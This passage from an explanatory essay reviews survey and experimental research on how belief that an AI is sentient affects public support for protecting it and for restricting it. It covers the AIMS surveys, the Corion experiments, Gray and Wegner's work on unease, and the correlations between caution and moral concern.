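| Recognises emotions | Not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | Not at all | 17.6 |
| Human-like body | No body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | Not at all | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | Not at all | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | Not at all | 10.6 |
| Complex program | Not at all | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | Somewhat | 8.4 |

The eleventh feature was the being's purpose. Social companions had an advantage of 8 to 12 points over beings made for business, entertainment or scientific experiments. The effects of moral judgment and emotion expression were not statistically distinguishable. Emotion recognition had a smaller effect than either, about the same as cooperation and a human-like body.

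A chatbot can write "I am sad" whether or not it feels anything. Ladak and colleagues described emotional behaviour rather than feelings because some people think AIs cannot have feelings and might have rejected a description that gave them some. Participants could still infer feelings from the behaviour, so the 22 points combine the answers of people who thought the being felt something with those of people who merely preferred an expressive machine.

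Two other results suggest that inferred feelings were only part of the reason. Recognising emotions does not require feelings, since software can sort photographs of faces into happy and sad, yet this ability had a larger effect than a human-like body. Trying to avoid damage is arguably a more direct sign that something can be hurt, but it had little more than half the effect of expressing emotions. That sign is ambiguous, though, because a robot vacuum cleaner that stops at the top of the stairs also avoids damage. Ladak and colleagues note that four of the five strongest features concern getting on well with people, and they suggest that humans give AIs moral consideration on condition that they mean well. If they are right, some concern for AI does not depend on seeing it as sentient.

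The method also required participants to choose one being from every pair, even if they thought neither could be wronged. A person who cared about none of the AIs would still have given 13 answers, so the results show which AIs people would rather spare but not whether they cared about any of them.

### Adding the word "sentient"

The AIMS survey comes closer to measuring how many people hold each view. In 2023, Anthis and colleagues put ten statements to the US public in two versions, one about "robots/AIs" and the other about "sentient robots/AIs".

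| Statement | Agree, all AIs | Agree, sentient AIs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% | 18.9 |
| Torturing them is wrong | 60.7% | 76.4% | 15.7 |
| Reprogramming them without their consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% | 15.5 |
| They deserve respect | 55.7% | 71.1% | 15.4 |
| I support welfare standards for them | 42.9% | 57.5% | 14.6 |
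| I support granting them legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% | 10.9 |
| Institutions should fund research that protects them | 41.8% | 52.0% | 10.2 |
| They belong in the moral circle | 36.2% | 44.6% | 8.4 |
| I would consider joining a demonstration against their mistreatment | 29.3% | 35.6% | 6.3 |
| I support campaigns against their exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% | 2.8 |

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests people take into account. Agreement was higher for sentient AIs on all ten statements, and on nine of them the gap was larger than sampling error would explain. The exception was the statement about campaigns against exploitation, where the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1.8 to 7.3 points, so there may be no difference. Perhaps the word "exploitation" already suggests a victim, even when the AI isn't described as sentient.

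The statements about sentient AIs went to the main 2023 sample, and those about all AIs went to 1,099 different people in that year's supplementary survey. This was not an experiment, because nobody assigned people to the two wordings at random. Both samples resemble the US population, so the people should be much alike, but the questionnaires differed more. The supplement dealt more with risks to humans, which may have made its respondents less sympathetic to AIs and so widened the gaps.

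Three questions about bans had the same wording in both surveys, so they give a rough idea of how much the change of survey mattered. Agreement differed by 4.5, 5.3 and 8.0 points. The gaps of 6 and 8 points for demonstrations and the moral circle might therefore have little to do with the word "sentient". The gaps of 15 points or more are much harder to explain by the change of survey, and they agree with what Pauketat and colleagues found when they did randomise.

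The two versions also bring different machines to mind. "Robots/AIs" may make respondents think of a robot vacuum or a chatbot, whereas "sentient robots/AIs" suggests something from a film, probably more intelligent and more like a person. These other qualities may explain part of the gap. The comparison is still useful for understanding how people would respond to a public debate over "sentient AI", because they would bring the same associations to it.

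### From cruelty to legal rights

The word "sentient" had the largest effect on support for statements about how people should treat an AI directly, such as whether they may damage or reprogram it. Its effect on support for legal rights was smaller, with a confidence interval of 6.7 to 14.9 points that barely overlaps the interval for physical damage, 14.5 to 23.3 points.

Support for protecting sentient AI also falls as the protection becomes more demanding. About three-quarters of people agreed that torturing sentient AI is wrong. In the same research, 65.2% supported safeguards for its wellbeing in scientific research, 49.2% supported a global ban on using it in medical experiments without its consent, and 47.9% supported a similar ban on using it for labour. Only 39.4% supported a "bill of rights" for it, and 37.7% supported legal rights. Support for legal rights had hardly changed from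 37.2% in 2021, despite the release of ChatGPT.

Lima and colleagues found much the same divide in 2020, when they asked about 1,400 people about 11 possible rights for AIs and robots. People tended to reject most of them, including freedom of speech and the right to enter contracts, but favoured protection from cruel treatment. Support for rights rose when participants read short texts correcting common misconceptions, and it rose most with a text that gave examples of other non-humans that already have rights and duties. Some of the resistance may therefore come from people who think machines can't have rights, and they may still care whether machines suffer.

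Support probably also depends on what people would have to give up. A person can refrain from torturing an AI without giving up anything, whereas an AI with legal rights might have claims against her or her employer.

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 US adults how much the law should protect nine groups, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible"). One group was AI capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming such AI exists. They then asked which groups include at least some "persons" and which should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases (legal standing).

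| Group | Desired protection, 0 to 100 | Includes some persons | Should have standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 93.7 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| The environment | 84.8 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Non-human animals | 73.0 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Humans in the far future | 63.0 | 61.8% | 41.4% |
| Sentient AI | 50.0 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Corporations | 48.1 | 54.0% | 66.7% |

Sentient AI came last on personhood and standing, and only corporations scored lower on desired protection. Martínez and Winter conclude that people do not think the capacity to feel is enough for legal status. But the same participants, on average, rated sentient AI's current legal protection at only 24 and wanted about twice that. Liberals wanted more protection for it than conservatives did.

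Personhood and standing are poor measures of how much people care about a group. Most participants would let corporations sue but wanted the law to protect them less than any other group. Fewer than half would give standing to humans of the far future, whose ability to suffer nobody doubts, presumably because it is hard to picture how someone not yet born could go to court. The same difficulty may explain why some participants refused standing to sentient AI. Answers also depend on wording. Anthis and colleagues asked what people should do if a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, developed the capacity to suffer. In that survey, 50.4% agreed that "we must respect their personhood", compared with the third of Martínez and Winter's participants who thought that sentient AI could include legal persons, perhaps because respect for personhood sounds like courtesy. In the survey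 by Anthis and colleagues, 67.9% agreed that we must avoid causing such models unnecessary suffering.

Martínez and Winter did not ask about AI that cannot feel, so the best estimate of how much sentience increases support for legal rights is the 11-point gap in the AIMS survey, despite the doubts about that comparison.

### When sentience carries little weight

The treatment of farmed animals is a reason to doubt that belief in sentience leads to protection. Few people who eat pork would deny that pigs feel pain. Caviola suggests that people might treat AIs the same way, believing them sentient but giving them no moral consideration or only limited rights.

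People in Martínez and Winter's survey wanted much more protection for animals than for sentient AI, at 73 points against 50. Animals can feel and the AI was assumed to, so feeling alone cannot explain the difference. People may care less about a machine's pain than an animal's, or they may never have fully accepted the assumption, just as the people who read about Emma did not believe she had feelings even when every expert said so. If they doubt that the AI feels, stronger evidence of its sentience should bring their support closer to the level for animals, but it would change little if they already accept that the AI feels and care less.

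Even the level of concern people have for animals does not guarantee them good treatment, as the demand for cheap meat shows. Participants in the AIMS survey seemed to expect something similar for AI. Anthis and colleagues asked them to imagine a future in which sentient AIs are widespread and to rate predictions from 1 to 5. Participants gave higher ratings to the predictions that humans would use such AIs in scientific and medical research (3.46) and exploit their labour (3.23) than to the prediction that the AIs' welfare would be an important social issue (2.94).

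## Why a feeling AI may or may not seem threatening

It is less obvious why people would fear a machine that feels pain than why they would want to protect it. Being able to enjoy a cool breeze doesn't make a machine any more able to hurt people, yet in the second Corion experiment, people who read about a machine that enjoys one rated AIs as more harmful. Pauketat and colleagues also point to studies in which people's fears about AI include its becoming conscious, along with invasions of privacy and the replacement of humans.

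Psychologists have suggested three reasons why an AI with feelings might seem threatening. People may assume that it also acts for itself, and fear that. They may find a feeling machine unnerving whatever it does. Or they may regard feeling as part of what makes humans special, and dislike sharing it with machines. All three could be true at once, but they predict different reactions to an AI that feels but doesn't act for itself, or the reverse.

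| Explanation | AI that feels but cannot act by itself | AI that acts by itself but feels nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred autonomy | Little or no threat | Threat |
| Unease at machine feeling | Unease | Little unease |
| Threat to human uniqueness | Threat, if people think of feeling as distinctively human | Threat, if people think of self-direction as distinctively human |

### Inferring autonomy from feeling

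On the first explanation, a reader who learns that an AI has moods and preferences assumes that anything with preferences will act on them, and she worries about what the AI might do. The same assumption is common in fiction. A character in *Star Trek: Voyager* explains that their world considers artificial lifeforms "sentient and responsible for their actions", as if responsibility followed from sentience.

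People make this inference outside fiction too. Weisman and colleagues found in 2015 that when people heard that something they couldn't see had emotions or could perceive, they also inferred that it had abilities such as moving around independently. Participants in the second Corion experiment did the same (d = 1.64), and their ratings of Corion's sentience and autonomy were strongly correlated (r = .78).

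If people fear sentient AI because they assume it can act by itself, telling them separately whether it can should remove most of the effect of sentience. This happened in Experiments 3 and 4, where sentience no longer had a detectable effect on Perceived Harm but autonomy still increased it.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the original effect inferred autonomy could explain. In Experiment 1, the autonomy description raised ratings of Corion's autonomy by 63 points out of 100 and Perceived Harm by 0.28 standard deviations. The sentience description in Experiment 2 raised the same autonomy ratings by 37 points, or 59% as much. If Perceived Harm rises in proportion to autonomy ratings, inferred autonomy should have raised it by about 0.16 standard deviations (59% of 0.28). The estimate falls to about 0.09 if it is based on the average effect of autonomy across all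 three experiments.

The actual rise was 0.32, so inferred autonomy would explain between a quarter and a half of it. But with only 256 participants, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.57, a range that includes both estimates. In Experiments 3 and 4, participants inferred much less autonomy from sentience, so by the same reasoning harm would rise by only 0.02 or 0.03, far too little for either experiment to detect.

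Other research also links autonomy to fear. According to Pauketat and colleagues' summary, *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) found that describing a robot as autonomous made people see more threat to human safety and resources, and to human identity and uniqueness. The description also worsened their attitudes to robots in general and increased support for halting robotics research. Feeling in control seems to have the opposite effect. Benke and colleagues (2022) found that people had more trust in chatbots that respond to emotion when they felt they had control over them.

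However, the link people make between autonomy and feeling may vary with the machine. Participants in the Corion experiments inferred feelings from autonomy, but Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Frischknecht in which people thought autonomous technology was less capable of pain and pleasure. An autonomous assistant with colleagues and a boss may seem like a person, while a self-driving lorry may seem even more like a machine because it needs no driver. If so, people will be more alarmed to learn that an AI can feel when they already picture it as someone with aims of its own.

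### What the path analyses add

Pauketat and colleagues looked for this process in their path analyses of Experiment 4. These analyses estimate how much the description changed participants' ratings of Corion's autonomy, and how well those ratings predict Perceived Harm among people who read the same description. Multiplying the two estimates gives an indirect effect, the part of the description's influence on Perceived Harm that appears to pass through perceived autonomy.

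The researchers report "some preliminary evidence" that the descriptions affected Perceived Harm in this way, but found no such evidence for AI Caution. They take the Perceived Harm result as support for the idea that sentience alarms people by making them think of autonomy.

Sentience could have an indirect effect on harm even though the experiment detected no overall effect. An indirect effect can be too small to show up in the total, or a second effect can cancel it out. For example, Corion's contentment might have made it seem harmless to some readers, while its apparent will of its own worried them.

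As with moral consideration, the path analysis cannot prove causation, because the researchers did not randomise participants' ratings of Corion. Participants gave those ratings before they answered the questions about harm, so the questions cannot have influenced the ratings. But an existing distrust of machines could make someone both rate Corion as more wilful and expect more harm from AI.

The experiments offer better evidence, because random assignment supports both the finding that sentience increased perceived autonomy and the finding that autonomy increased Perceived Harm. It remains uncertain whether autonomy that readers infer worries them as much as autonomy that a text states outright. A vague sense that a machine has a will of its own might worry readers less than seven plain statements that it acts independently, or it might worry them more because they have to imagine the details.

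Inferred autonomy explains the rise in caution in Experiment 2 less well, because autonomy itself did not detectably increase caution in any experiment. A small effect could have gone undetected, though. People who saw more harm in AI were also more in favour of bans, with correlations between .45 and .58 in the four experiments, but autonomy raised Perceived Harm by only about 0.16 standard deviations on average. Even if the whole correlation came from fear leading people to support bans, a correlation of about .5 would mean that autonomy raised caution by only about 0.08 standard deviations, which is no larger than the margin of error of the combined experiments.

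The bans in the AI Caution measure also fit this fear poorly, since none of them targets autonomous machines. A reader worried about machines that set their own goals might well support halting research on them, which is much closer to what Złotowski and colleagues asked about. A question about banning AI that acts without human approval would have tested more fairly whether autonomy makes people more cautious.

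### Unease at a machine that feels

Some people find a feeling machine creepy even if they don't think it will do anything. Research on this reaction began with the "uncanny valley", which the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. He thought people would like robots more as they looked more human, until they looked almost human and became unsettling. Gray and Wegner suggested in *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012) that a human face unsettles people because it makes the robot seem able to feel.

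Gray and Wegner first recruited people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed each of them one of two 12-second videos of Kaspar, a lifelike robot. One video showed its face and the other only the wiring at its back. Viewers rated how uneasy, unnerved and "creeped out" they felt from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The average was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. Those who saw the face also thought Kaspar more capable of pain and fear, but no more capable of planning and self-control. The link between perceived feelings and unease was only a correlation, as Gray and Wegner noted. The same is true of the Corion path analysis.

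In their second experiment they therefore removed the face and varied whether the machine could feel. They gave each of 45 people one of three descriptions of a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. It was like an ordinary computer but more powerful, could plan and control itself, or could feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". Average unease was 1.22 for the ordinary computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 3.27 for the one that could feel.

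Perceived autonomy cannot easily explain this result, because readers gave the feeling computer and the ordinary one the same average rating for planning and self-control, 1.83 out of 5. In the second Corion experiment, by contrast, sentience greatly increased perceived autonomy. The Delta-Cray had no job or boss, so perhaps readers found it easier to imagine it suffering than making plans.

The experiment had only about 15 people per description, though, and the difference between the feeling computer and the ordinary one was more than four standard deviations. Effects that large are rare in psychology, although they can occur when a description is so strange that nearly everyone reacts the same way. The experiment needs repeating with more people and other machines.

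Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) later found a similar pattern in four online experiments using descriptions of new robots. A robot with feelings seemed eerier to people than one that could plan and control itself, which in turn seemed eerier than one that was simply a tool. In Gray and Wegner's experiment, planning had made no clear difference. Stein and colleagues (2020) found that a complex AI seemed eerie with or without a human-like body, while a simple algorithm seemed eerie only in such a body. Psychologists now call unease at a machine's apparent mind, rather than its appearance, the "uncanny valley of mind".

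Gray and Wegner think that feelings in a machine disturb people because they violate a deep expectation about what machines are like. If so, a human without feelings should disturb people too. They gave 44 people a picture of a man with one of three descriptions. Average unease was 2.88 when he was described as unable to feel, 1.98 when he was described as unable to plan, and 1.88 when he was described as normal. So a capacity for feeling is not unnerving in itself, since people were also unnerved by a man who lacked it.

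The unease might fade as people get used to machines that talk about feelings, because expectations can change. Grundke's dissertation at the University of Würzburg offers some indirect evidence for this. In two online experiments with 335 and 536 people, participants felt uneasy about robots that could read human minds. They disliked emotion-reading robots less, perhaps because people read one another's emotions every day. But reading an emotion is different from having one, and neither experiment followed people as they got used to a robot.

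Unease about one machine also differs from perceived threat, because it is a feeling about a particular thing rather than a belief about what AI will do. Someone can find wax figures creepy without believing they are dangerous, or believe that trading software could wipe out her pension without finding it eerie. Gray and Wegner asked people how creeped out they were, but not whether the Delta-Cray would hurt anyone. Pauketat and colleagues asked about harm from AIs in general, but not whether Corion was creepy.

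The two sets of results therefore don't contradict each other. Readers of Experiments 3 and 4 may have found the sentient Corion eerie without thinking AIs any more harmful than other readers did. Unease would become perceived threat only if people treated their discomfort as a sign of danger and then extended that judgement from one machine to all. According to research that Pauketat and colleagues cite, people do sometimes judge AI in general by what a single AI has done. But Corion only enjoyed a breeze and was blamed for a mistake, so readers had little to generalise from.

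According to Pauketat and colleagues' summary, Kitchens and Meier (2025) found that people feared an AI with both cognitive and emotional capacities more than one with either alone. The study concerned fear and perceived existential threat, which are closer than creepiness to a belief about harm. People might think that a machine able to reason about its own suffering has a motive to retaliate. The Corion experiments don't clearly support this finding. In the largest one, the version of Corion with both autonomy and sentience did not make AIs seem significantly more harmful than the other versions did. But these experiments don't test the finding directly, because autonomy is different from cognitive ability, and Corion could do calculations and solve problems in every version.

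### Threats to human uniqueness

Psychologists who study hostility between groups distinguish realistic threats from symbolic ones. A realistic threat is to something tangible, such as jobs, energy supplies or human survival. A symbolic threat is to a group's sense of what it is, including its values and uniqueness. A translator who expects AI to take her work perceives a realistic threat. An amateur poet with no income to lose may still perceive a symbolic threat if machine-written verse seems to make human beings less special.

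Kamide and colleagues collected comments from 900 people in Japan who had watched videos of human-like robots in everyday life. According to Ferrari et al., many people feared that someone would use the robots for evil, and many also feared for human relationships and human identity. Someone with the second kind of fear could be troubled even by a robot that never harmed anybody.

Whether sentience poses a symbolic threat depends on whether people think of feeling as distinctively human. Pauketat and colleagues, drawing on research into which capacities people regard as uniquely human, suggest that people mostly do not. Chimpanzees and chickens also feel pain and perceive the world, so a machine that does the same does not take away anything unique to humans. People seldom credit animals with wisdom or self-government, so on this view an AI that directs itself threatens human uniqueness more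 than an AI that feels.

Gray and Wegner make nearly the opposite argument. They cite research suggesting that people consider feeling more fundamental to being human than planning or self-control, and that people see an especially wide gap between humans and robots in the ability to feel. They conclude that people are happy to have robots that do things, but not robots that feel things.

These views differ partly in what they compare humans with. Humans differ from chickens in self-direction and from computers in feeling, since computers have carried out tasks on their own for decades. Someone who learns that an AI is sentient could make either comparison. However, Gray and Wegner's own data only weakly support the second. They asked 28 people how well various terms described typical humans and typical computers, and the gap was no wider for feeling than for planning and self-control.

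The comparison may also shift as AI improves. Santoro and Monin (2023) found that after people learned about advances in AI, they rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. Pauketat and colleagues call this the "AI effect" and suggest it could make sentience threatening. If machines can write essays and win at chess, people who want to feel different from them may see love and grief as more important to being human. Learning that a machine also felt them would then upset these people more than it would have when machines could only calculate.

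The Corion experiments are not a good test of any of this. The researchers acknowledge that their questions about harm and bans do not separate realistic threats from symbolic ones. Someone who finds a feeling machine insulting to humanity but safe has no reason to score high on Perceived Harm. AI Caution might capture that reaction better, because two of its three bans are on enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, which blur the line between people and machines. A threat to human uniqueness could therefore raise AI Caution without changing Perceived Harm.

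That did not happen in Experiments 3 and 4, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But Corion's feelings were fairly basic, since it enjoyed cool air and could be irritated or excited, much as a dog can. An AI that felt guilt, pride or homesickness might threaten people's sense of being unique far more, even if it had no more autonomy than the sentient Corion.

### Why caution rose only once

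None of the three explanations fits all the AI Caution results. Sentience raised AI Caution by 0.30 standard deviations in Experiment 2, lowered it by 0.15 in Experiment 3 and left it almost unchanged in Experiment 4. After the third experiment, Pauketat and colleagues suggested that the news or their own labels might be responsible.

The explanation based on news coverage is that Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, when people were hearing much more about AI. Blake Lemoine's claims about LaMDA had started a global conversation about AI sentience a little earlier, according to a preprint of the AIMS paper by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024). In 2021, 69% of US adults already thought AI might harm people in the country, and 51% thought it might harm them personally. These fears had grown by 2023.

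But a general rise in fear would affect everyone in an experiment, whichever description they read, so the news could explain the results only if it changed the difference between the groups. Everyone may have become so worried that describing an AI as sentient could not worry them more. That seems unlikely for Perceived Harm, because the autonomy description still increased it in Experiments 3 and 4.

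The news could instead have changed what people imagine when they read about an AI. Someone who once pictured a film robot might now picture a chatbot that helps with homework, and a chatbot with feelings may seem more odd than dangerous. This would fit Gray and Wegner's idea that unease comes from violated expectations, since people who have used an emotional-sounding chatbot may be less surprised by a machine with feelings. No one has tested whether this happened.

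The label explanation depends on the pilot finding that many people think sentience includes free will. Participants in Experiment 3 who read under one heading that Corion was sentient, and under another that it had no autonomy, may have found this contradictory and reacted unexpectedly. The labels alone cannot be the problem, because Experiment 2 used them too. If labelling the two capacities separately had hidden a real rise in caution, the rise should have returned when Experiment 4 removed the labels, but it did not.

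The contradiction remained without the labels, because readers of one version still learned that Corion felt intense pleasure and could never turn itself on. Pauketat and colleagues accept that a sentient AI without autonomy is harder to imagine than an AI with both capacities, only autonomy, or neither. Some participants may not have known what to think of such an AI.

Chance probably deserves more weight as an explanation than the researchers gave it. If sentience had the same true effect on caution in all three experiments, results would vary this much only about seven times in a thousand, based on a calculation from the published statistics. But this set of results stands out because it is the most scattered of eight, one for each combination of the four attitude measures and two capacities. If the eight were independent, there would be around a 5% probability of at least one varying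 this much by chance.

Chance could also explain why caution fell in one of the last two experiments and stayed flat in the other. Their results differ by about 0.15, which is less than twice the standard error of that difference. The rise in caution in Experiment 2 most needs explaining, and that experiment had the smallest sample of the three. Small experiments often overestimate an effect when they find one, because only a large difference reaches significance in a small sample.

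The most useful next step would be to repeat Experiment 2 exactly, with as many people as Experiment 4 had. If caution rose again, the later results would probably be due to those experiments telling readers whether Corion could act by itself. If it did not, the original rise would have come either from chance or from something about the period before ChatGPT. Those two explanations would be very hard to tell apart now, because researchers can no longer recruit a cross-section of people who have never heard of ChatGPT.

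## Whether the same people want protection and caution

Even if sentience had increased both support for protection and caution in every Corion experiment, the two increases could have come from different readers. Suppose a hundred people read about an AI that can feel. Thirty of them become one point more willing to protect AI, and thirty others become one point more willing to ban it. Both averages rise by 0.3 points, but nobody has changed on both measures. Researchers can't tell from the averages whether this happened, because each participant reads only one description and nobody knows how they would have answered after reading the other.

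Polls have the same limitation. Even if most people agree that AI deserves respect and most want to ban it, fewer than half may hold both views. To find out how many do, researchers need to compare each person's answers to the two questions.

Even then, a difference between people doesn't show how any one person would change. People who exercise often have a lower resting pulse than people who don't, yet exercise raises a person's pulse while they do it. Similarly, people who see a mind in AI could be less cautious on average than people who don't, even if news that AI can suffer made each of them more cautious.

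### How far two majorities must overlap

In the main 2023 AIMS survey, 71.1% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect and 61.5% supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI. If both figures describe the same group of people, at least 32.6% of the group must have held both views, since the figures add up to 132.6%, and at most 61.5% could have.

But the two percentages may be based on different groups of people, because AIMS excludes "no opinion" answers and someone with a view on respect may have none on bans. The table shows how the overlap, as a share of everyone surveyed, depends on how many people had no opinion on each statement.

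| No opinion on each statement | Smallest possible overlap | Overlap if the views are unrelated | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 19.3% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| 20% | 6.1% | 28.0% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 0% | 21.4% | 43.1% |

If about a quarter of people have no opinion on each statement, the two majorities might not overlap at all in the worst case, where the people without an opinion are different for each statement. If they are the same people, at least 32.6% of the rest hold both views. The Sentience Institute has published the individual answers, so anyone can count the exact overlap.

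Because each view is popular, 43.7% of people with an opinion on both would agree with both even if the views were unrelated, so a large overlap would not show that the two go together. The two AIMS percentages are compatible with any correlation from about −0.50 to 0.81, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. They therefore do not show whether people who want respect for sentient AI are more or less likely than others to want it banned.

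### Two clusters of attitudes

More direct evidence comes from the 2023 supplementary AIMS survey, in which attitudes fell into two clusters (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). The risk cluster contained perceived threat, caution and the belief that AI endangers human existence. The moral cluster contained concern for how people treat AI, trust in AI, positive emotions towards it and the belief that large language models have minds. Risk attitudes were positively correlated with one another and negatively correlated with moral attitudes. People who supported a bill of rights for sentient AI tended to score lower on the risk attitudes.

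The researchers describe a possible trade-off between caution and moral consideration for AI, and say that more caution has been associated with less moral consideration in every AIMS survey so far. They worry that continued news coverage of AI's dangers could reduce people's moral concern for AI, but they note that their data are only correlational and call for experiments.

The moral cluster also includes trust and positive emotions, which suggests another explanation, that people differ in how much they like AI in general. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may trust it, think it clever, want people to be polite to it and see no reason for a ban, while someone who dislikes AI may give the opposite answer to every question. These differences would produce the two clusters even if concern for AI had no effect on caution. A fairer test of the trade-off would check whether, among people who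 like AI equally, those who care more about its treatment are less willing to restrict it.

The survey's measure of mind perception is also a weak measure of perceived sentience. It averages 14 abilities that people might see in large language models, and only two of these, experiencing emotions and having feelings, are clearly about feeling. Four others are understanding human values, upholding them, keeping to goals that are safe for humans and being friendly. People who think language models have safe goals and uphold human values have an obvious reason to fear them less, whether or not they think the models feel anything.

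Pauketat and colleagues found that people tended to see these abilities together in three groups: friendliness with rationality and analytical thinking, emotions with feelings, and seeking power with having motives and choosing goals. A single average across the abilities could therefore hide opposite relationships with caution, if people who see AI as friendly are less cautious and people who see it as power-seeking are more cautious.

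The belief that AIs should be subservient to humans did not clearly belong to either cluster, as it had no clear relationship with people's fear of AI or their concern for it. Someone can apparently want humans in charge without being especially afraid of AI or indifferent to how people treat it.

### How strong the relationship is

The negative relationship is weak in larger samples. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) combined the main AIMS surveys of 2021 and 2023, with 2,401 participants in total. People who saw more mind in current AIs were slightly less supportive of the three bans that make up the AI Caution measure (r = −.12) and perceived slightly less threat (r = −.15). Perceived threat and support for bans were much more closely related to each other (r = .47), as in the Corion experiments.

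A correlation of −.12 is weak. If answers follow a bell curve, about 46 in every 100 people who see more mind in AI than average are also more cautious than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The correlation between threat and caution is stronger, at .47, which means that about 66 in every 100 people who see more threat in AI than average are also more cautious than average.

Only half of the mind perception index used for these figures is about feeling. The researchers also counted "no opinion" on a ban as the midpoint of the scale, so someone who had never thought about a ban scored the same as someone with an average attitude. This probably makes the correlations somewhat less accurate.

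Testing whether mind perception predicts caution in its own right requires holding other attitudes fixed. The paper's regressions, which estimate the separate contribution of several factors, use caution to predict something else, so they don't answer this. But the published correlations are enough for a rough calculation. The table gives the results as standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations caution changes when mind perception increases by one standard deviation.

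| Held fixed | Coefficient for mind perception |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.12 |
| Politics and exposure to AI | −0.10 |
| Politics, exposure to AI and perceived threat | −0.04 |
| All of these, plus techno-animism and anthropomorphism | −0.04 |

Techno-animism is the belief that artificial things can contain a spirit, and anthropomorphism here is the tendency to attribute consciousness, intentions and emotions to machines. With everything in the table held fixed, the coefficient is smaller than its margin of error of about ±0.05, while perceived threat has a coefficient of 0.44. The calculation leaves out age and religion because the paper doesn't report their correlations with caution.

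People who see more mind in AI are slightly less in favour of bans, mainly because they also feel less threatened. Among people who feel equally threatened, mind perception barely predicts support for a ban. If seeing a mind in AI makes people less afraid of it, and being less afraid makes them less keen on bans, then mind perception reduces caution and −0.10 is the better estimate of its effect. If fear instead makes people less willing to see a mind in AI, −0.10 mostly reflects the effect of fear.

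Fear of AI could well make people less likely to see it as sentient. A person who wants AI banned may find it more comfortable to believe that nothing would suffer from the ban. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, point to similar behaviour with animals, where research has connected eating meat with denying that animals are sentient.

### Caution and expectations about AI welfare

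The regressions in the combined AIMS data are still useful for judging the trade-off. Pauketat and colleagues tested how well caution and perceived threat predicted people's expectations of a future with widespread sentient AI, controlling for demographics, mind perception and other attitudes.

| Prediction about the future | Caution alone | Caution, others fixed | Threat alone | Threat, others fixed |
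|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy for AI rights will be necessary | −.14 | −.03 | −.18 | −.06 |
| AI welfare will be an important social issue | −.11 | −.03 | −.14 | −.03 |
| Reducing the share of unhappy AIs will be important | −.06 | −.01 | −.06 | .03 |
| People will treat AIs cruelly | .00 | .05 | −.01 | .05 |

Taken alone, caution is associated with a slightly lower expectation that AI welfare will matter. With the other factors held fixed, this relationship almost disappears, and none of the coefficients for caution in the first three rows is statistically significant. Perceived threat still predicts less need for advocacy, but only weakly. Mind perception is a stronger predictor, with coefficients between .18 and .20 in the same three rows.

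These are predictions rather than wishes, so a person may expect nobody to care about AI welfare and still be appalled by the prospect. But two of them come close to a moral judgement, since they concern whether advocacy is necessary and whether reducing unhappiness is important.

Surprisingly, the last row shows that more cautious people expected slightly more cruelty to AIs when the other factors were held fixed. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that some people may favour bans because they think developing sentient AI would lead to cruelty. For those people, caution would be a form of protection. The relationship is tiny, though. The predicted difference in expected cruelty between people with the lowest and highest possible caution scores is about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

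Many people can hold both views despite weak negative correlations like these. If respect for sentient AI and support for a ban on it had a correlation of −.14, the strongest in the table for caution, about 41% of people with an opinion on both would agree with both statements. The figure would be 44% with no correlation and 37% with a correlation of −.30. The overlap depends mostly on how popular each view is.

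### What fear predicts

In 2021, Pauketat and Anthis surveyed 300 Americans through Prolific and analysed responses from 283 of them. They measured realistic threat separately from symbolic threat, which they call identity threat. They had predicted that people who felt more of either would give AIs less moral consideration.

The results mostly did not support this. Pauketat and Anthis give full results for three outcomes: how much mind people expected future AIs to have, how wide a range of beings they cared about, and how much they excluded AIs from considerations of fairness. Realistic threat did not significantly predict any of them. People who felt more identity threat expected future AIs to have somewhat more mind (a coefficient of .13), the opposite of what a simple trade-off implies, but the association was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

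With the other factors held fixed, negative emotions such as fear, anger and disgust also did not predict less moral consideration on these outcomes, while positive emotions predicted less exclusion (−.29). This is hard to reconcile with a trade-off in which fear reduces sympathy for AI.

However, the survey doesn't rule out a weak trade-off like the one in the AIMS data. With 283 people, a true correlation of −.12 would reach significance only about half the time. Pauketat and Anthis also controlled for prejudice against AIs for not being biological, which was the strongest predictor of exclusion (.48). If fear leads to that prejudice, their analysis would have attributed part of fear's effect to the prejudice. The later AIMS paper cites this survey as finding that realistic threat predicted less support for policies to protect AI, which is not among the three outcomes reported in full.

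The researchers also tested whether the relationship was curved. A person who feels no threat to human identity may think of AI as just a tool and see nothing to protect. Someone moderately uneasy may feel that way because AI seems a little like a person, and so may grant it some moral standing. Someone who feels severely threatened may become hostile. For identity threat, four outcomes showed a curved relationship, including support for AI rights and the value people placed on future AIs' feelings. According to the later paper, moral consideration was higher at moderate levels of threat. Realistic threat showed no such pattern.

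This account of how fear and concern could rise together and then separate is attractive, but it rests on a poor measure. People answered the measure's three items inconsistently (Cronbach's alpha = .50), and Pauketat and Anthis doubt whether identity threat from AI is a single thing. A straight-line correlation would miss such a curve, so a weak overall correlation between threat and concern does not show that they are unrelated.

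### People who are sympathetic and wary at once

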